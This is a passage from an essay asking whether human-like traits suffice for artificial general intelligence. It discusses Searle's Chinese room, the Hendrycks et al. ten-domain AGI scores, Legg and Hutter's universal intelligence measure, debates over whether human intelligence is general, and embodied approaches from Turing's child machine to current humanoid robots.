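The brain simulator reply is even closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal. Suppose that the program reproduces the sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who reads the story and answers the questions. If that program does not understand, it seems that the Chinese speaker does not either. Searle answers by imagining that he operates a set of water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. Each junction corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and he follows rules for which valves to open until the right answer comes out. Searle says that neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but leave out whatever it is about real brains that produces understanding.

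In every version, Searle assumes that the machine answers as well as a person would, and the room replies as well as a native speaker. He denies that the room, the robot or the pipes understand what they are doing. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he discusses replacing a patient's neurons with chips. One outcome he considers possible is that her consciousness shrinks as the chips go in while her outward behaviour stays the same. Searle accepts that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the powers of the brain that produce thought, but he rejects the claim that a program alone is enough.

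So the Chinese room, like Block's lookup robot, is relevant to the sufficiency claim only if AGI requires more than success at tasks. An emulated engineer who understood nothing but designed bridges as well as the original would be AGI under the capacity definition. Someone who defines AGI as requiring understanding can deny that the emulation is AGI, but should then stop using the term as a measure of what a machine can do.

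Bishop draws a stronger conclusion from Searle, Penrose and his own argument about the cup of tea: some parts of human mentality will always be beyond computers, so a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. Of the three arguments, only Penrose's would support a limit on performance. Bishop has better evidence in a study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who caused a neural network to misclassify images by making changes too small for people to notice. A lack of understanding might help to explain this failure of performance. Searle's example assumes that the room never makes such a mistake.

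### Building the faculties separately

Engineers might instead build each human faculty by whatever method works and then combine the results. To do this, they would need a list of the faculties. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their list from research on human intelligence tests. By their definition, a machine has AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult.

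Their source is Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical analysis of how people's scores on different tests vary together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors.

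Each of the ten remaining domains carries 10% of the total, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. Each domain is divided into smaller abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for working out a hidden rule, two for deduction, two for judging what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting when the rules of a task change without warning. GPT-5 scored 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on these, for a total of 7. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

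They published scores for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
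| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
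| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for long-term storage, which means neither could do the sample tasks, such as summarising the ending of a novel draft the user had shown it the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published totals for later models, and in August 2026 their project page still showed only these two. The 57% is therefore the score of a model more than a year old. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99.9% with special supporting software. These results can't be converted into a ten-domain total. Even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would add only three points to GPT-5's score, and most of the missing points were in memory, perception and speed.

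Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, expects ordinary research and engineering to supply most of what is missing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay written with Laura Hiscott, he gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a later note on the essay that newer models had made him more confident.

### Whether the faculties would work together

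A machine with a high total score might still be unable to do much. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also warn that developers can use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. For example, a model that retains nothing between conversations can reread a huge transcript each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks.

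Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking a plain average at all, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. A system that scored 100 in one domain and 25 in another would get 62.5 with p at 1, 50 as p approaches 0, and 40 with p at −1. Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. He calculates that if a model like GPT-5 scored 30 out of 100 for long-term storage instead of 0, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, but his own measure would rise substantially.

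The stricter scores describe an uneven system more fairly, but they depend on further choices. With p at 0, a single zero should make the whole score zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. He also notes that his 24% is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The comparison is weak support because there is no reason for percentages on such different scales to agree.

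Fourati's method also cannot show whether the faculties work together, because it starts from the same ten separate scores. A nurse might notice that a patient sounds more breathless than yesterday, remember that a doctor changed his medicine that morning, and decide to call for help. A set of ten programs, one for each domain, would include one that can hear breathlessness, one that can store yesterday's sounds and one that can reason about medicines. All ten could get full marks on separate tests, but they would not call for help unless something directed the hearing program to compare today's sounds with yesterday's and passed the result to the reasoning program in a form it could use.

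Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the abilities depend on one another, and some of their tasks combine several. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and one test requires the system to monitor pictures and sounds at once and spot repetitions. A set of unconnected programs would fail these tasks, so a score of 100% would be evidence of considerable coordination. It would be weaker evidence that the system could carry out long projects in which nobody sets the next task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition omits autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

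In people, a set of short tests can indicate a much wider range of ability because someone who does well in one broad domain usually does well in the others. GPT-5 does not follow this pattern, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so testers have less reason to assume that a machine's good scores will carry over to untested tasks. A complete copy of a brain avoids this problem because it includes the connections between the faculties, which engineers working from a list of faculties would have to supply themselves.

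### Whether the definition settles the matter

If AGI is defined as a score of 100%, a machine with all ten faculties at the required level qualifies. The sufficiency claim would then be true of that set of traits, but only by definition, so we would learn nothing new about the machine from it. The same holds for definitions that require human-like processes. The ten domains do at least concern what a system can do, and a machine could pass using methods quite unlike a person's. The definition therefore makes human-level performance sufficient for AGI, whether or not the machine is human-like in other respects.

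The broader wording, about matching the versatility of a well-educated adult, leaves open whether the ten domains cover all of that versatility. A machine could pass every test and still be unable to manage an office or learn a trade, which would show that the domains had missed something. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus explains that he signed the paper, although he doesn't agree with every detail, because he supports the attempt to spell out what a flexible, general mind involves. He prefers this to definitions based on profits or jobs. On that reading, the list is a hypothesis about which faculties make up general intelligence.

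Other researchers have already made a different list from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) measures generality by giving half the weight to sensing and movement and half to the average score on four cognitive abilities. A machine with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50% on that measure but could get 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues can also exclude complete copies of real people. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree implies, and their sample questions are in English. A complete copy of an ordinary graduate from Shanghai could therefore fall short of AGI by this measure, even though it could do everything she can.

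## Whether human intelligence is itself general

The argument from a complete copy assumes that AGI requires only the abilities of a competent adult. If people are not general intelligences, a perfect copy of a person isn't one either, and even the strongest version of the sufficiency claim is false. Whether people qualify depends on whether "general" covers only the kinds of tasks people face or every task that any mind could learn.

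### Tasks that people cannot learn

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, takes the wider view. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites customers to try it. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that such a machine would not be AGI:

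1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Other agents can learn some things that no human can.
3. So humans are not general.
4. So a machine that can learn only what humans can learn is human-level but not AGI.

Most of the evidence Yampolskiy gives for the second step comes from specialised programs. Programs can predict a person's age and whether she smokes from an image of her retina, recover a password from the sound of typing, and estimate what a speaker's face looks like from her voice. He thinks that people cannot do these things without computers and are unlikely to learn. But hardly anyone has spent years practising on retinal images with the smokers labelled, so the examples don't give strong evidence that people can't learn these tasks. Yampolskiy suggests a stricter test, which is to show from the speed of human thought that a person would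 need more than 120 years to learn a task, but he does not apply it to any of his examples.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, holds that "human intelligence is nowhere near general", and Yampolskiy quotes his main example. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a fixed random order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the picture would arrive far apart. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain has mostly local connections. A learning program that assumed nothing about which inputs were neighbours would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled signals. But it would probably need more examples to learn from ordinary pictures than a program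 that assumed nearby inputs were related, so the brain's specialisation is also part of what makes people good at seeing.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, cites a limit on human intelligence that experimenters have measured, whereas nobody has performed LeCun's operation. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

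LeCun and Yampolskiy draw opposite conclusions from such limits. LeCun says AGI does not exist and people should speak only of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy expects AGI to be possible and to learn everything that can be learned, which would make it equivalent to superintelligence.

LeCun has the stronger argument if Yampolskiy's first step is taken literally. For any machine that follows a fixed program with no random element, someone can design a two-button game that the machine loses every round. The designer works out in advance which button the program would press in each round if it had lost every earlier round, and makes the other button the winner. A second machine that included the first one's program among its hypotheses could notice the pattern and win from then on. The first machine therefore fails to learn something that another agent can learn,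 and the designer could design a new game that the second machine always loses. Yampolskiy limits AGI to what agents can learn efficiently, which might exclude contrived games like these, but his definition then depends on how much time and computing power count as efficient.

Chollet avoids this problem by distinguishing "generality", the ability to handle new tasks across the whole range of human experience, from "universality", the ability to handle any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. By these definitions, people are general but not universal. A complete copy of a person would then be a general intelligence, and LeCun's shuffled nerve example would show only that it was not universal.

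### One form of intelligence among many

Korteling and colleagues also emphasise human limits but accept that people have general intelligence. They place humans far ahead of other animals on a relative scale, but say humans may be quite low on an absolute scale that runs up to whatever physics allows. By one estimate they cite, human working memory handles only about 10 to 50 bits per second. They trace such limits to evolution, because nervous systems adapted to perceive and move over more than a billion years, while abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old.

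This history makes people poor judges of how hard a task is. Most people find it much easier to recognise a friend in a photograph than to multiply two six-digit numbers, but recognising the friend takes far more computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. The paradox gives some support to Yampolskiy's complaint that people look for intelligence only in areas they understand. A set of tasks that looks varied to us might be a small and peculiar sample of the tasks a mind could face.

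Korteling and colleagues conclude that human intelligence is one of many possible forms of general intelligence. This does not undermine the sufficiency claim, because copying any of these forms would produce a general intelligence.

Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, objects to using a human scale at all. The trap is to assume that an intelligence will be similar to ours, and measurable in our terms, because we made it. He defines general intelligence relative to a system's "sensory scope", the range of situations it can sense and respond to. The system's responses must suit each situation and succeed about equally often across that scope. One of his examples is a female cichlid fish that lays her eggs in empty shells and gets other fish to help move them. If a predator appeared, she would presumably stop preparing to breed and try to reach safety. By this standard, an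 animal with a very narrow sensory scope might still have general intelligence.

Dolgikh recognises that this makes it hard to compare a very successful system in a simple environment with a less successful one in a complex environment. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the argument for general readers, describes general intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of complex problems consistently and flexibly in different contexts. A competent adult meets that description much more easily than a cichlid, and a copy of her would too.

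Dolgikh also expects machine intelligence to move steadily further from ours. He argues that a system free to adapt in any way has at least as many options as a restricted one, so its best option is at least as good. He infers that the most successful systems will be able to revise their own goals, and that they will diverge from people because machines change much faster than species evolve. The point about options is correct, but it doesn't show that an unrestricted system would find its best option or that the restrictions would rule out anything useful. If machines did diverge, tests designed for humans would become a worse guide to their abilities, but a copy of a person would still be as general as the person.

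### Adding up success across environments

A measure of general intelligence that does not mention humans would help to settle how general people are. The best-known attempt is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward. Almost any task fits this format, because the designer of the environment decides what earns the reward. In a coin-guessing game, for example, the agent's action is its guess and it gets a reward when it is right. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

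Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

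Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Agent A does best in the most complex environment and agent B in the simplest:

| K | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| **Total** | | | **0.3625** | | **0.4875** |

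B gets the higher score, although A's unweighted average is 0.57 and B's is only 0.43.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the full measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100 bits, which is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore score well while being helpless in nearly all the environments the measure covers.

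The scores also depend on which computer runs the programs, because a description that is short on one computer may be longer on another. If a different computer swapped the K values of the first and third environments in the table, A would score 0.625 and B only 0.2625. Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that this is not guaranteed in general. For any behaviour that a program can produce, some choice of computer brings its score close to the highest possible. Such a computer gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from that behaviour ends all reward forever. AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the top score on the original computer, can score close to the lowest possible on another. These choices of computer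 are contrived, but nobody has found a natural choice that everyone must accept.

The measure ignores how an agent succeeds. Legg and Hutter say they would accept a gigantic lookup table like Block's if it did well enough. They leave out understanding and consciousness except where these affect performance, and they ignore how much computing power the agent uses. They do count how quickly it learns, since a slow learner misses rewards.

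Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Finding the shortest description requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run for a very long time with no way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter therefore present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by trying agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

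How humans would score on this scale is therefore unknown. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some existing learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, but they say it is difficult to know without experiments. Yampolskiy goes further and claims, citing Legg's definition, that if someone had combined the programs of 2020 into one system, it would have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems. However, his average is unweighted, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure. If every possible problem counts equally, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that all methods do equally well. Legg and Hutter avoid this result only because they weight problems unequally.

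The measure could show that one agent is more general than another, but someone would still have to decide how high a score counts as AGI.

### Standards that no individual meets

Some practical definitions of AGI require far more than any individual human can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

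No person could meet the performance part of this standard. A tax lawyer might beat nine out of ten tax lawyers, but she would also have to beat nine out of ten actuaries, novelists, software engineers and translators. Nobody lives long enough to train for all these occupations, and few people have the talent to reach the top tenth of even two or three. A complete copy of her would have the same limits, so if this standard defines AGI, the copy is not AGI. The sufficiency claim is then false even for a robot that reproduces a person's complete functional organisation.

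Software can be duplicated, so a thousand copies could each train for a different job. This would help with the shortage of time, but every copy would have only the lawyer's talents, which may not include writing fiction. The copies could also fail the cost condition just because computers were too expensive. If computers became cheap enough, the same copies could meet it without having become any more intelligent.

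The high standard suits a survey about the economy, where the event of interest is software that can compete with specialists everywhere. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. A machine could match any one person and still fall far short of this standard, so quoting 2050 as the date when a machine will match a human being misreads the forecast. The ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues sets a lower standard but still excludes most individuals.

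### People as the agreed example

Humans are the only example of broad intelligence that everyone accepts, so a definition that excludes all of them is arguably no longer a definition of general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that researchers who define intelligence without reference to humans soon end up speculating. They criticize Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, they say, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons would be intelligent because it reproduces in a compost heap.

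The worm is a good objection to that wording, but it does not show that a definition has to mention people. A definition that requires success across a wide range of environments can give the worm a low score, because it achieves very few goals in very few places. The human example is more useful as a check on a proposed definition, which is flawed if it ranks a competent adult below a worm or a chess program.

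Landgrebe and Smith treat human dialogue as a necessary test of AGI because they think a machine would need it for any work people might want done. A robot that moves goods has to understand warnings and instructions, a program that processes insurance claims has to understand what claimants write, and a telephone agent has to hold a conversation. These examples show that a machine without language would be inconvenient to employ, but not that it would lack general intelligence. A brilliant engineer doesn't lose her general intelligence when she works in a country whose language she can't speak.

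Landgrebe and Smith then argue that no machine can pass the test. They claim that AGI is impossible because programs need mathematical models and no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. One reason they give is that what a person says next depends on more than the current state of the conversation. A program can handle this by taking the whole conversation as input, and Legg and Hutter's agents also base each action on everything that has happened so far. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that dialogue varies too much for any collection of examples to be large enough to learn from, and that recordings leave out what speakers take for granted.

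These reasons were more persuasive in 2019, when Siri and Alexa could serve as examples of how far dialogue systems had got. By 2024 even Dolgikh, who doubts that language models truly reason, accepted that a model could converse plausibly for a long time without most people suspecting anything. He would also reject the test because it measures a machine by its likeness to people.

### Tools and institutions

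Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument for the generality of human intelligence. They argue that people have few instincts suited to a particular habitat but can adapt to new environments by using tools, among which they count language. They call this adaptability "seemingly without limits" and identify it with general intelligence. On this view, Yampolskiy's examples partly support the claim that human intelligence is general. No unaided person can recover a password from the sound of typing, but people wrote the programs that do it. Engineers might even build a device for LeCun's example that works out which fibres belong together and puts them back in order.

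Yampolskiy excludes such help by comparing machines with people who have no computers. This is partly fair, because a person who reads an answer off a screen may understand nothing about how the program found it, just as the operated android understood nothing its operator said. But people built the computers they use, whereas the android did not build its operator. If general intelligence includes the ability to make whatever a task requires, a comparison that takes away what people have made will underestimate their intelligence.

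The argument from tools works better for humanity than for any one person. Nobody could mine the metals, make the chips and write the software in an ordinary computer alone. Each generation also inherits methods that no individual could rediscover in a lifetime. Yampolskiy allows that his combined AI might not outperform humanity as a whole. A complete copy of one engineer would have her ability to use tools, learn from books and work with colleagues, but to do as much as she does, it would also need the tools, the books and colleagues willing to work with it.

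## Whether a human-like body and upbringing produce general intelligence

A complete copy of an adult would have all of that adult's abilities from the start. But people acquire those abilities over years of handling things, moving around and learning from others, and some researchers think a machine must do the same. On this embodied view, intelligence develops through sensing and acting with a body, so researchers should build AGI by giving a machine a human-like body and something like a childhood.

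### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed giving a machine a human-like upbringing without a human-like body. He suggested that researchers could write a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program, and assumed teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

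Turing expected the machine to have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, got an education because she and her teacher found a way to communicate. Two years earlier, in 1948, he had considered giving a machine a full body. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Turing wrote that a sure way to make an intelligent machine was to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery. The machine would then roam the countryside to learn for itself, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Turing decided that this was too hard for the technology of the day.

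The weak point of the plan is its comparison of an infant's brain with a notebook. A chimpanzee has hands, good eyesight and a strong interest in what others do, but one that grows up in a human family does not learn fractions. How much a pupil learns from its upbringing depends on how its brain can already use experience. If engineers built a machine that could use experience in every way an infant's brain does, they would have something close to a complete copy of an infant, and it would be no surprise if it grew into a competent adult. If the machine could do less than that, the lessons might not work.

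### Cog

In 1992, Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started building a humanoid robot called Cog. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence requires the kind of experience with people that infants get. They made Cog look human for two reasons. First, they thought people would be more likely to treat a human-shaped robot like a child, and so to teach it. Second, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson had argued that what people think depends partly on how their brains are built, so a machine with a similar structure might come to work in a similar way.

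Cog had a head, a trunk and two arms that could move in most of the ways a person's can, and it saw through video cameras. Its builders also planned to give it hands, hearing, touch, a voice, legs and a flexible spine. They wanted it to work out for itself how its movements changed what it sensed. For example, it learned to point at things by moving its arm, checking through the cameras where its hand had ended up, and correcting the next attempt.

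Development of Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot is now in the MIT Museum. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had argued that the group should have built Cog as a software simulation, because he thought robotics was a software problem.

Cog never came close to general intelligence, but this is weak evidence against the embodied view, because Cog had only part of a human body and nobody looked after it around the clock for years as parents look after a child. The project counts against the more optimistic idea that the rest of a child's development will follow once a robot has eyes, arms and friendly company.

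### Whether a body is necessary

Most defenders of the embodied view claim that a body is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is sufficient. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), for example, argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a general-purpose robot has to understand the physical world and its own body, since a child-sized robot and a truck-sized one would have to reach the same goal in different ways. In their view, even abstract planning needs this knowledge, because a route is only feasible if the robot fits under the ceiling and the floor can bear its weight. They also argue that language gives only one interpretation of reality. Their example is that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm.

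The banana example shows that somebody must have had the experience, but it doesn't show that the machine must have had it. A person who has never eaten a mango can learn from others which ones are ripe.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman makes a more general objection in *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009). He complains that people often combine a tautology, that a robot which perceives and acts in the world must have a body, with a false premise, such as that intelligence requires a particular type of body. Tan and Jaiswal's point about general-purpose robots is close to the tautology, and they admit that it is perhaps their least interesting argument. Their definition of embodiment also allows the environment to be virtual, so a program controlling a simulated body could meet their requirement without a physical one.

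Sloman also thinks that the emphasis on bodies has held up research, because people building a physical robot have to solve too many problems at once. The Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* argues instead that working with real robots is the fastest way to discover what researchers have overlooked. In the 1960s, for example, researchers whose programs could solve calculus problems did not yet know of Moravec's paradox, and they expected a toddler's abilities to be easy to reproduce by comparison.

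The same essay concedes that a mind doesn't need a body. When researchers asked its author whether a blind paraplegic is still intelligent, he said that of course such a person is, because the brain still contains the mechanisms that evolved to control a body. On this view, a mind needs those mechanisms to imagine, predict and form concepts, but engineers could build them in some other way. This position is sensible, but it implies that the necessary trait is part of the mind's functional organisation and that legs and hands are a convenient way of developing it.

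Even if general intelligence requires a body, having one is not enough. A robot vacuum cleaner senses its surroundings and acts on them, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Someone who believes a body is enough would have to add that it must be human-like and that the machine must learn from its experience. Today's humanoid robots are the best available test of the first condition and a partial test of the second.

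### How a robot turns words into movements

Many of the robots that fold laundry or clear tables in recent demonstrations run on a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey the field from the end of 2022 to October 2026. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts on the web, so it can connect the word "towel" with the sight of one.
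2. They train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains an instruction, what the cameras saw, the positions of the robot's joints and the movements the robot made.
3. In use, the model receives an instruction, the current images and the current joint positions. It produces a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out the sequence while the model prepares the next one. This keeps the motion smooth, because the model may run only a few times a second while the motors need tens of commands a second.

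The model π(Aₜ | oₜ) assigns a probability to each sequence of movements Aₜ that the robot could start at time t, given the observation oₜ. The observation is what the robot observes at that time, including the instruction.

The formula includes nothing from before time t, and Kadam and Parsa confirm that most of these models respond only to the present moment. If a drawer stuck yesterday, such a robot won't pull harder today unless its developers have retrained it since. A few newer models keep a memory. MemER, for example, stores selected images from earlier in a task. This helps with tasks that require it to remember things for several minutes, but a child's upbringing depends on remembering things for years.

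### Where the demonstrations come from

Much of the training data comes from people who operate robots remotely. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, describes the usual method. An operator moves a second copy of the robot, which the first one imitates, or wears a headset and uses hand controllers. The operator repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Operators get no sense of touch and no good information about the forces at the robot's wrists, and they can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson estimates that the movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel because the robot can pinch, pull and see how the cloth is lying.

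A model called π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of such data, according to Kadam and Parsa. A child is awake for roughly that long before her third birthday. But operators recorded π0's data on several kinds of robot and chose the movements, whereas a child learns in one body and spends much of her time trying things to see what happens.

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (November 2026) describes a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" at the Shanghai company AgiBot, where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. It may be the closest thing robots have to a school, although the human teachers control the robots' movements.

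Remote operation also makes finished robots look more capable than they are. At a robotics summit in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said that most humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or limited to very specific routes and tasks, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Mediafax. The Californian company 1X sells a household humanoid called NEO that has only basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder or unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If the expert takes over to make a bed, the result is evidence of the expert's abilities, as with the android whose operator sat in the next room.

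### Acrobats that cannot chop vegetables

Robots have become very good at moving their bodies. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that they can do backflips, dance in step and run a half marathon faster than a person. But they cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. At a conference Goldberg had just attended, about 3,000 robotics researchers heard a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and about 80% voted that they would not. Goldberg also told the interviewer, who had assumed that a humanoid robot might also need human-like intelligence, that "humanoid" refers only to the robot's shape.

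Simulation explains much of the gap. A robot can practise a backflip in a virtual world thousands of times in a few seconds, and what it learns works on a real floor because the simulated physics is close enough. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, calls a robot trained this way a "blind gymnast". According to The Economist, it performs the routine perfectly until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child, then falls over because it cannot adapt. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, also credits better hardware. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), he says the humanoids at RoboCup, an annual football competition for robots, no longer need people to follow them around in case they fall. But he also says that no humanoid yet works well enough to replace a person, and that a robot on wheels would do better at most jobs.

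The commercial record is consistent with this. Counterpoint, a research firm cited by The Economist, estimates that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and collectors of training data. One humanoid, made by the Californian company Figure, did do real factory work. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, it moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding. The robot showed impressive endurance, but it did one job at one kind of workstation, and Market Business News reports that BMW put up extra barriers around it.

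In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots of every shape, task by task. Robots that deliver food, carry goods and inspect remote sites are in commercial use. So are some that pick up varied items in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the best at this, is an arm fixed in place. Assembling IKEA furniture is still at an early stage of research. In the closest demonstration, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws.

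### Brooks on touch

Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoids would not learn to use their hands well, however much money companies spent on training them. Many people think enough examples of people using their hands will produce dexterity, because programs learned to transcribe speech, label images and write fluent text from enormous numbers of examples. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. If dexterity depends on touch, a program that learns only from video is missing the most important data.

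He has good evidence that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

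Brooks also objects that most projects train a robot to go directly from what it senses now to what it does now, as in the formula above. He suspects that people follow a plan for the whole action and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expects that no one will profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast, but his evidence about touch does not depend on it.

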